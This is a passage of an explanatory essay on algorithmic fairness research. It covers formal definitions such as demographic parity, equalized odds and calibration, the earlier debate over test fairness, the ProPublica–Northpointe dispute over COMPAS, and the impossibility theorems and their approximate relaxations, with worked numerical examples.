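# From fairness metrics to sociotechnical critique: the turn in algorithmic fairness research and its bearing on AI alignment

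## How did fairness become a mathematical question?

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether decisions based on computer predictions, such as who gets a loan or who stays in jail before trial, treat people justly. The modern field dates from about 2011. Much of the early work took an approach that may be called formal fairness, in which researchers defined fairness as a mathematical property of a model's inputs and outputs and then built models that had the property. Researchers soon proved that several reasonable definitions cannot all hold at once, and critics argued that fairness is a property of institutions rather than of models. Many researchers now describe fairness as *sociotechnical*, meaning that they treat a technology and the people, organisations and rules through which it acts as one system. This change matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as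 intended or, more demandingly, in accordance with human values, because some alignment researchers also define properties formally and try to prove that systems have them. The history of fairness research might be a precedent for such work, a warning to those doing it, or a warning against abandoning it.

### From records to a decision

A predictive model starts from records of past cases. A bank's records describe earlier borrowers' employment, credit history, and whether they repaid. A learning program looks for patterns that connect these details to the result, and uses them to give each new applicant a risk score, which is the estimated chance of some outcome, in this case default. To turn the score into a decision, the bank needs a threshold, say 50%, above which it refuses the loan. Some American courts use a similar process. A tool turns an arrested person's criminal history into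 an estimated chance of rearrest, and a judge sees the estimate before deciding on release or detention. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) caution in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a review of the field's definitions, that the score estimates how often the outcome occurs among people with the same recorded details, who may differ in everything the records leave out.

This sequence only partly determines what happens to an applicant. The bank also chooses where to advertise, loan officers follow the score or override it, and a refused applicant may or may not be able to appeal. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) separates the sociotechnical system, which includes all of this, from its technical subsystem. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Bian, 2025) likewise calls fairness a socio-technical property rather than a purely technical one. The formal definitions mostly concern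 the technical subsystem, and a small table is enough to state the best known.

Suppose a bank tests its model by lending to 100 applicants from group A, regardless of their scores, and waiting to see who repays.

| Group A | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs (here 40%). The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged (15 of the 60 who repaid, or 25%). The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome who are not flagged (10 of the 40 who defaulted, also 25%). The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (30 of 45, or 67%). *Predictive parity* holds when this value is equal across groups.

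*Calibration* is defined on the scores rather than the flags. A model is calibrated if, in every group, the outcome occurs for 30% of people with a score of 30%, and likewise for every other score. If 20 people in group A and 10 in group B have a score of 30%, six people in A and three in B should default. Mitchell and colleagues note that a flexible model with enough representative data can be calibrated without any effort towards fairness.

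The bank then repeats the test with 100 applicants from group B, of whom 20 default. The model flags 10 of these 20, and 5 of the 80 who repay. The positive predictive value is again 67%, so flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups, and a loan officer could reasonably call the model fair. A reliable borrower in group A would disagree, because the model wrongly flags 25% of the people who repay in that group and only about 6% in group B. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to a difference in viewpoint. Error rates group people by what they actually do, which is closer to the perspective of the people being assessed. Predictive value groups them by the model's prediction, which is all that the decision-maker knows at the time.

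### What each definition asks of a developer

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that hiding group membership from a model is an ineffective way to make it fair, because other details in the records, such as the languages spoken at home, can reveal the group. Developers therefore need a rule about the model's results.

*Demographic parity* requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

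P(loan | group A) = P(loan | group B)

In the example the bank would lend to 55% of group A and 85% of group B, so the model fails parity. It also fails a looser version, based on an "80% rule" from the legal literature, which requires only that the lower rate be at least four-fifths of the higher. The moral case for parity usually begins with doubt about the outcome data. The records may measure one group's behaviour less accurately than another's, or they may show a real difference that results from injustice, as when lower wages lead to more defaults. Mitchell and colleagues add that for some decisions, such as release from jail, the person concerned prefers one result whatever happens afterwards, so the decisions alone show who benefits. A developer who accepts this reasoning has to bring the rates together. They can adjust the data so that it no longer reveals the group, train the model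 on a representation with the same property, or set a separate threshold for each group.

Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could meet the requirement by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and almost at random in the other. This can happen without malice when the bank has little data on one group. They also point out that parity rules out even a perfect predictor, since a model that made no mistakes would lend to 60% of group A and 80% of group B. This second objection is weaker if the default rates themselves reflect unfair treatment, because a perfect predictor would then reproduce that unfairness.

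Their own proposal, *equalized odds*, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The decision may depend on the group only through the outcome:

P(loan | outcome, group A) = P(loan | outcome, group B), both for people who repay and for people who default

Equalized odds reflects the idea that people with the same actual outcome should be treated the same, whatever their group. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. A weaker form, *equal opportunity*, applies only to people with the advantaged outcome, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group.

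Hardt and colleagues ask the developer only to adjust the trained model's output, not to change the model itself. For equal opportunity, one threshold per group is enough. In the example, a higher threshold for group A would reduce the number of reliable borrowers whom the model flags there, but it would also miss more defaulters. Equalized odds requires two rates to match at once. Separate thresholds may not achieve this, and the developer may then have to randomize some decisions: applicants below one cutoff get the loan, applicants above another do not, and a weighted coin toss decides the cases in between. An applicant might find it strange to call this fair. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in the method, because the adjusted model can perform no better for any group than it does for the group it predicts worst. The bank thus bears the cost of poor prediction and has a reason to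 collect better data.

The same paper also proves a limit on what such criteria can detect. Demographic parity and equalized odds are "oblivious", meaning they depend only on the joint statistics of group, outcome and prediction. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which these statistics are identical. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial record with group membership, which looks like profiling. In the other, the most accurate score uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between the groups. Many people would judge the two situations differently, but an oblivious test must pass both or fail both.

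Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had already criticized group parity on different grounds, arguing that it can be met while individuals are treated unfairly. A firm that wants to exclude a minority could deliberately select unqualified members of that group, meet the parity figure, and later cite their failure as grounds for excluding the group. A recruiter could also choose the wrong people through ignorance. If the most talented students in one community go into engineering and those in another go into finance, a search among economists will miss the most talented students in the first community, even if it selects from both at equal rates.

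Their alternative, *individual fairness*, requires similar treatment of similar people. The model gives each person x a set of probabilities M(x) over the possible decisions, and someone supplies a distance d(x, y) that measures how far any two people differ for the task at hand. The condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants stand at a distance of 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of the better offer, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%. The developer obtains the distance and then solves an optimisation problem, a linear program, that serves the bank's own aims as well as the condition allows.

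The definition depends almost entirely on the distance. A bank that gave every applicant the same chance of a loan would satisfy the condition under any distance, and a badly chosen distance would permit almost any discrimination. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects the definition to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Few people oppose this idea, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes, people who agree that like cases deserve like treatment still disagree about which similarities matter morally. Dwork and colleagues called the availability of the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, in public and subject to revision. Later researchers tried to avoid specifying the distance by asking people only whether particular pairs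 of individuals ought to get similar treatment. Either way, a person has to make the hard moral judgement before the definition can be applied.

### The debate over fair tests

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found many of the same definitions in an earlier debate among American test researchers, between 1966 and 1976. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had outlawed discrimination by employers with 15 or more workers and by federally funded bodies, including universities, and people immediately asked whether hiring and admission tests broke the new law.

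T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first quantitative account of test bias. She considered a test biased for a group if a single line, fitted to all students' test scores and college grades, consistently predicted that group's grades too low or too high. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias, but later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted the grades of black students. In 1966, Robert Guion wrote that unfair discrimination in employment occurs when people who are equally likely to succeed at a job are not equally likely to be hired, though he recognized that nobody can observe a person's probability of success.

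Critics outside the profession were less patient. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests in 1969, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, demanded one in 1974 on tests not corrected for cultural bias. Defenders of testing replied that interviews would introduce more subjective bias.

In 1971 Robert Thorndike shifted the question from whether a test is fair to whether it is used fairly. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. The bank in the example would not meet this criterion, since it makes 55 loans in group A, where 60 people would repay, and 85 in group B, where 80 would. Thorndike saw that a criterion about groups and a criterion about each individual's predicted performance "will always be in conflict".

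Richard Darlington proved a version of this in the same year, by rewriting the rival criteria as correlations. Suppose that group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with true performance, and that the test score has a correlation of 0.5 with it. The criteria then prescribe different correlations between group and score:

| Criterion | Rule | Required correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 |
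| Thorndike's | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Group affects score only through performance | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No correlation between group and score | 0 | 0 |

No test can have all four values. Cleary's criterion and Thorndike's agree only when the test predicts performance perfectly or when performance is uncorrelated with group. (Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the restatement of Cleary's criterion also requires normally distributed variables, a condition Darlington did not mention.) Thorndike's value lies between two of the others, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

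More definitions followed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed the definition that Hardt and colleagues would call equal opportunity in 2016, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to the subject, in which Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick set out the condition now known as equalized odds. They dismissed it, partly because they mistakenly thought it required equal base rates. In fact, a model can have error rates of 25% both in a group where 40% default and in a group where 20% do.

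After that issue, research on quantitative definitions seems to have stopped. The participants' writings suggest why. Petersen and Novick feared that models built to satisfy group parity could legitimize the discrimination they were meant to correct, and wanted to weigh the social value of each outcome instead. Linn wrote that the models contained implicit values that needed to be addressed explicitly, which statistics could not do. Looking back in 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky called the results disappointing and concluded that "there were no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness". Hutchinson and Mitchell think researchers lost touch with the practical needs of politics and law as they pursued an unambiguous test of fairness. This is plausible, but it is a judgment made in hindsight, and Congress and the courts gave researchers no clear standard to follow.

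Test designers still use a narrower method from that period, *differential item functioning*, which looks for individual questions that people of equal ability answer correctly at different rates in different groups. Its narrow scope probably helped it survive, because designers could compare each question with the rest of a test they controlled and did not have to decide what a fair admissions policy was.

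Adjusting scores fared worse. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank each applicant only against members of the same ethnic group, which amounts to a separate cutoff for each group. By the middle of the decade this "race-norming" was hotly disputed, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The group-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues recommended in 2016 have much the same form, although they serve a different definition of fairness.

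### Why formalisation appealed again

For computer scientists, a formal definition makes a claim checkable. Omer Reingold, who directs a research collaboration on the theory of fairness, says in Communications of the ACM's *Formalizing Fairness* that cryptographers made progress by replacing the everyday word "secret" with many exact definitions, each of which a given system provably does or does not meet. Without similar definitions of fairness, a company can call its software fair and nobody can show otherwise. Reingold's colleague Aaron Roth accepts the method but is uneasy about the word "fairness", and would rather speak of particular technical disparities. The definitions also suited tools that computer scientists already had. Individual fairness generalises *differential privacy*, a formal guarantee that the answer to a query reveals little about any one person in a database, and Dwork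 and colleagues applied techniques from differential privacy to fairness.

Demand also came from the White House, which warned in a 2014 report that big data could encode discrimination in automated decisions, and in a 2016 report called for "equal opportunity by design". Hardt and colleagues cited both reports and observed that there was no vetted method for doing this.

Lawyers, reporters and companies had motives for joining in beyond the mathematics and official demand. Narayanan, a computer scientist who helped write the field's textbook and later moved on to other work, argues that each group had its own reason. Legal scholars found new puzzles in established antidiscrimination law, and calling for the enforcement of existing law was easier than calling for new policy. Journalists found that readers responded more strongly to a racial disparity than to a missing right of appeal. Civil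 rights groups could use a biased algorithm to draw attention to old inequalities, partly because bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of scattered human decisions. People who wanted redistribution hoped that technical language would allow progress without a partisan fight, but Narayanan thinks this hope was false.

In his account, companies found talk of fairness much less threatening than calls for systemic reform, because they could respond to it with their own technical adjustments and procedures. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) is harsher, describing a corporate-sponsored field that sought to redefine legal categories such as discrimination "in advance or in place of regulation".

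The founding papers partly support this. Dwork and colleagues advertised that their guarantee "frees the vendor from regulatory concerns". But they also distrusted the vendor enough to keep people's data out of its hands, and they wanted the measure of similarity to come from outside the company and be open to public argument. Narayanan admits that he is generalizing, and he offers a participant's recollection rather than a survey of motives. His account does explain how such a mixed coalition could hold together. Its members could agree that models should be fair while leaving open which equality a fair model must satisfy. That became much harder in 2016, when journalists and a software company judged the same tool, COMPAS, by different equalities.

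## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk-scoring tool that Northpointe, now called Equivant, sold to American courts. A defendant answers a questionnaire after arrest, and the software turns the answers and some official records into a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of a new offence. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

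In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation that called the software biased against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. Reporters obtained the scores of everyone whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They put medium and high scores together as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. For the people whom they believed they could follow for two years, the counts were as follows (the base rates come from the same counts):

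| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as White defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated White defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants.

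Northpointe published a 37-page reply in July, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company relied on predictive parity, the bottom row of the table. In both groups, about 60% of higher-risk defendants had a new arrest, so the label meant much the same for a Black defendant as for a White one. In a passage that ProPublica quoted in its answer, the company described the unequal errors as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. An earlier Northpointe study had also found that the score ranked people about equally well in both groups. Given two defendants of whom only one reoffends, it ranked the reoffender higher 69% of the time among White defendants and 67% among Black defendants.

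Northpointe also complained that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rates. Counting only high scores does lower the rates, to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants, but it raises the ratio between them from about two to about three. Outside researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) sided with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, blaming ProPublica's finding on faulty statistics and arguing that the right test was calibration, which COMPAS passed.

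The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them in its answer to the company, where it wrote that 45% of Black higher-risk defendants were misclassified, against 23% of White ones. The share of higher-risk defendants who had no new arrest was in fact 37% for Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% for White defendants (349 of 854), so White defendants were misclassified slightly more often by this measure. The 45% is the share of Black defendants *with no new arrest* whom the tool flagged as higher-risk.

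The data had a more serious fault, first described in print in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019). The reporters kept a person in the two-year file if they could observe that person for two years or if the person had a new arrest within two years. Anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 could therefore enter the file only through a new arrest, and 998 people did. Without them, the two-year recidivism rate for all defendants drops from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the base rates and predictive values in the table are too high. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive rates depend only on people with no new arrest and so do not change, and Barenstein found little change in the false negative rates.

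### An identity that links the rates

The two sides mostly agreed about the counts but disagreed about which row of the table measures bias. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the values in the rows constrain one another. Her result follows from an identity that takes a few lines to derive.

Let b be the base rate in a group of N people, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. A total of bN people will have a new arrest, and the tool flags bN × (1 − FNR) of them. The other (1 − b)N people will have none, and the tool wrongly flags (1 − b)N × FPR of them. Since PPV is the correct share of all flags, the ratio of wrong flags to correct flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV. So

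[(1 − b) × FPR] / [b × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and therefore

FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

A group's false positive rate is the product of the odds of the outcome in that group, (1 − PPV)/PPV, and 1 − FNR, where PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate. This follows from the definitions of these terms, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction about any group. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do.

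Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Both groups have two wrong flags for every three correct ones. But the group with the higher base rate has more correct flags, and therefore more wrong ones, and these are spread over fewer people without a new arrest. Someone who will not be arrested again has a 40% chance of being wrongly flagged in that group and a 17% chance in the other.

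Now suppose a developer equalises the error rates at the second group's values, 17% and 40%. In the first group the tool still finds 300 of the 500 people with a new arrest, but it wrongly flags only about 86 of the other 500. Its PPV there rises to 300 out of 386, or 78%, against 60% in the second group. Predictive parity is gone, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged defendants from the two groups differently. (The developer would also need better predictions for the first group, because a higher cutoff reduces wrong flags only by missing more people who do have a new arrest.)

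A developer can also bring the first group's false positive rate down to 17% by holding its PPV at 60% and flagging far fewer people, but the false negative rate then rises from 40% to 74%. Chouldechova found the same problem in the Broward data, where matching the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest. A developer can equalise any two of PPV, the false positive rate and the false negative rate across the groups, but not all three.

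The rule has an exception when the PPV is 100%, which no recidivism tool comes close to achieving. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, whatever the base rates, and its false negative rates can also be equal.

The identity explains much of the gap that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had the same PPV and false negative rate for Black defendants as for White defendants, the difference in base rates alone would raise the false positive rate from 23% for White defendants to 38% for Black defendants. The actual rate for Black defendants was 45%. The rest of the increase comes from their lower false negative rate, though their slightly higher PPV partly offsets its effect.

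It also exposes a mistake in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*. Northpointe had accused the reporters of ignoring base rates. They answered with likelihood ratios, which divide the share flagged among people with a new arrest by the share flagged among people without one. The ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for White defendants, and the reporters concluded that, among defendants with higher scores, White defendants were more likely to reoffend. Their own table shows the opposite, with 59% for White defendants and 63% for Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag *raises* the odds of a new arrest, and White defendants started from lower odds. When base rates differ and predictive values are equal, likelihood ratios have to differ.

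ProPublica's regression was better evidence. After controlling for criminal history, age, gender and later recidivism, it showed that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a higher score. Chouldechova ran a similar check on people with no new arrest. The odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. So these recorded differences do not explain the whole gap. This does not settle the argument with Northpointe, because the identity also holds within every subgroup. If rearrest rates differ between Black and White defendants with similar records, a tool with predictive parity among those defendants will again have unequal errors.

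Later in 2016 Chouldechova tried the remaining option, giving up predictive parity. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, she reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups. The predictive value stayed at 59% for White defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. On ProPublica's counts, giving Black defendants the error rates of White defendants would cut wrong flags from 805 to about 420 and raise missed rearrests from 532 to about 910. The total number of mistakes would hardly change, so the article overstated the result by presenting it as a gain in accuracy. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to detain someone needlessly than to release someone who is then arrested again.

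### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's result concerns flags, but courts see scores, and part of the defence of COMPAS rested on calibration. Calibration is similar to predictive parity but needed a separate proof, because a calibrated score can lack predictive parity at a given cutoff if one group's scores lie further above it than the other's. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ProPublica that he and his colleagues began by asking "can we fix it?", hoping that a better score would satisfy both sides.

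Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that in general nobody can. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: every score matches the actual frequency of the outcome in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

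The two balance conditions extend equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates from flags to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the recorded details allow perfect prediction or the two groups have the same base rate.

Both exceptions are possible in principle. With perfect prediction, everyone gets a score of 0% or 100%, and all three conditions hold. With equal base rates, a court could meet the conditions by giving every defendant the base rate as a score. A judge would learn nothing about any individual from that score, but in some cases a more informative score also meets the conditions.

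The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues holds even if the developer knows the exact chance of the outcome for every combination of recorded details, the details reveal a person's group, and the developer can randomise. A better algorithm using the same records therefore cannot avoid the result.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Consider everyone in a group who has a score of 30%. If there are 50 of them, their scores add up to 15, and by calibration 15 of them have the outcome. The same is true at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Dividing by the size of the group gives

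b·x + (1 − b)·y = b

or, rearranged,

y = [b / (1 − b)] × (1 − x)

For each base rate, this is a straight line in x and y. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the point (x, y) must lie on both groups' lines. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the lines are y = 1 − x and y = (3/7)(1 − x), and they meet only where 1 − x is zero, at x = 1 and y = 0. The same is true for any two different base rates. Scores must lie between 0% and 100%, so these averages are possible only if everyone with the outcome has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of 0%, which is perfect prediction.

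Away from that point, the lines show the size of the conflict. If the average prediction for people with a new arrest is 70% in both groups, the average for people without one must be 30% in the first group and about 13% in the second. If the predictions improve until the average for people with a new arrest is 90% in both groups, the averages for people without one fall to 10% and about 4%. Better prediction narrows the gap between those two averages but doesn't change their ratio.

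Demographic parity, which here means equal average scores across groups, also conflicts with these conditions when base rates differ. A calibrated score's average in each group must equal that group's base rate, so the averages differ. If a score is balanced for both classes, the group with the larger share of people in the higher-scoring class has the higher average. The two groups' averages are then equal only if people with and without the outcome have the same average score.

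One might hope to escape by asking for a little less than exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of the theorem to meet this hope. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of people with the outcome is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. Here f(ε) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as ε does, and the proof gives a formula for it:

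f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For an error of 1%, f is about 0.105. The Broward base rates differ by about 12 percentage points, so a score within 1% on all three conditions would have to average at least 89% among people with a new arrest. For an error of 5%, f is about 0.32, which is larger than the difference in base rates, so the formula excludes nothing. This is more because the bound is loose than because the conditions are easy to satisfy approximately. With exact calibration and a tolerance of 5% on both balance conditions, the line equation still requires an average score of about 88% for White defendants with a new arrest.

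Real scores are far from that. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, notes that in its own analysis of the Broward data, Northpointe put the score's ranking accuracy at about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What remains unproved

Northpointe could say the theorems vindicate it, since they show that a tool with predictive parity will have unequal error rates when base rates differ. ProPublica could reply that the company chose predictive parity and that this choice harmed Black defendants. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either reading. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation about which definition to give up, and later writers have had to look for philosophical reasons to rank the conditions, or for ways to relax them.

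Chouldechova leans towards giving up predictive parity, at least in some cases, but she has to add an assumption about how courts use the score. She imagines a rule under which flagged defendants get the longest permitted sentence and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the longest and shortest sentences. With the Broward error rates and a gap of ten months, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than their White counterparts. Under such a rule, it is hard to dismiss the error rates as irrelevant.

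The argument changes when the same score is used for a different purpose. Federal probation officers use a risk tool partly to decide who needs help to avoid reoffending, so being flagged can benefit someone. The person with the most to complain about may then be the one the tool fails to flag. Two courts could use identical scores with identical error rates and have good reasons to worry about different errors.

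The theorems are also no evidence that human judges would be fairer. The proof covers any way of assigning people an estimated chance of some outcome, including a judge's private estimate, and Raghavan accordingly traces the problem to "the very act of predicting risk". The theorem doesn't cover a judge who detains people on other grounds, but that judge's decisions may still be unfair. Comparing judges with tools requires evidence about how judges decide. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical instruments predict more accurately than professionals do, and she argues for improving the instruments rather than abandoning them. But a more accurate predictor may still distribute its mistakes unevenly. Whether courts should detain people based on a prediction at all is a separate dispute.

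The theorems also do not prove that fairness is impossible. Calibration is achievable by itself, and so is equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues had shown by adjusting thresholds. Kleinberg and colleagues left open when a calibrated score can also satisfy one of the two balance conditions. Satisfying one might be enough where one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A person may care about none of these conditions and consider a bail hearing fair if the defendant has a lawyer and a chance to contest the evidence.

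The press was less careful. ProPublica's headline said that bias was mathematically inevitable, and its article said the design of such formulas guarantees they will wrongly flag Black defendants more often than White ones. Unequal base rates and imperfect prediction do make a disparity inevitable, but only on at least one of several measures. A developer could equalise the false positive rates and accept very unequal false negative rates instead. Calling every such disparity "bias" also assumes an answer to the question ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about.

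Finally, the theorems take the recorded outcome as given. In Kleinberg and colleagues' medical example, more women than men carry a disease, so any imperfect estimate of carrier risk will violate one of the three conditions. This follows from the arithmetic of unequal base rates alone. In Broward County the recorded outcome was a new arrest, while courts care about new offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people counted as false positives may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the measured base rates and error rates could both be misleading, and the theorems cannot correct them because they start from those rates.

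## Do the theorems settle anything in practice?

### How much slack is enough?

Few people would call a tool unfair because its false positive rate was 20% in one group and 21% in another. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined how far the impossibility theorems still apply when the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value can each differ between groups by a few percentage points.

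Chouldechova's identity shows why this helps. With the Broward base rates of 51% and 39%, no realistic tool can match all three values exactly, but the identity permits these:

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 28% | 23% |

Every gap is five points or less. In the group with the higher base rate, the flags are slightly more reliable and the tool misses slightly more people, and both differences hold the false positive rate down. (The approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues uses a stricter standard. Its tolerance is relative, so at 5% an average score of 20% in one group could differ from the other group's by only about one point.)

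Even approximate equality soon becomes hard to achieve as the difference in base rates grows. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, and the predictive values are again 65% and 60%, the false positive rates come within five points of each other only when the tool misses about 75% of the people with the outcome in the first group and 70% in the second.

Bell and colleagues derive a formula for an easier version of the problem, with overall accuracy in place of predictive value. If the tolerance is γ and the base rates differ by g, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that can meet the conditions is

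4γ/g − 4γ²/g²

provided that g is at least 2γ. A tolerance of five points and a gap of 20 points give 75%. This sounds generous, but accuracy was never the hard case. A tool with both error rates at 25% in both groups is 75% accurate in both, whatever the base rates. For predictive value they found no such formula, so they had a computer count the solutions in whole percentage points. Over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points, and the solutions were densest where both base rates were near 50%.

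Bell and colleagues then tested five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school tests, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and an American population survey. These yield 32 combinations of an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race. For each combination, an optimisation program looked for a set of k people that met all three conditions, with a predictive value of at most 70%. It succeeded for at least some values of k in 29 of the 32. Success did not depend only on the size of the base-rate gap. The program found no solution for German-language test results among rural and urban pupils, whose base rates were 27% and 9%. It succeeded for travel times to work by race, where the largest gap was 21 points but the base rates were closer to 50%. They conclude that a five-point tolerance can work with base-rate gaps of up to ten points, and in some cases 20,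 though they are unsure how far these figures generalise.

The program had access to the outcomes, which no lender has when choosing borrowers. Bell and colleagues reason that if a fair selection exists, a model that makes it also exists, but that model could be just a list of whom to choose. They leave open how to find a usable model.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, raise this objection and report a test with trained classifiers. They trained a neural network on the COMPAS data and on American income data with five groups, then adjusted its output with separate thresholds and some randomisation. They aimed to bring four gaps within about five points: in the rate of positive predictions, in the two error rates and in predictive value. Averaged over 50 runs, the results were:

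| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | Income, before | Income, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% | 79% | 69% |
| Gap in positive predictions | 28 points | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Gap in false negative rate | 27 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 19 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Gap in predictive value | 7 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| Gap in outcome rate among people not flagged | 3 | 15 | 8 | 23 |

On ProPublica's counts, predicting that nobody will be rearrested is right about 53% of the time, so on COMPAS the adjustment lost roughly half of the accuracy the classifier had added over that baseline. A better adjustment of the same scores would gain little, since even an "oracle" that used the test outcomes reached only 62% and 69%. The adjustment also made a low-risk label mean different things in different groups, which none of the four conditions forbids. When Jiang and Dobriban also required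 the label to mean nearly the same thing across groups on the income data, accuracy fell from 78% to about 57%, even though they had doubled the tolerance and dropped two of the other conditions.

This test is stricter than Bell's because it includes demographic parity, which conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from a condition that neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had asked for. Jiang and Dobriban have shown that Bell's existence result does not guarantee a good classifier, but they have not shown how much accuracy a classifier would lose by meeting Bell's three conditions alone.

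### What equal treatment costs a small programme

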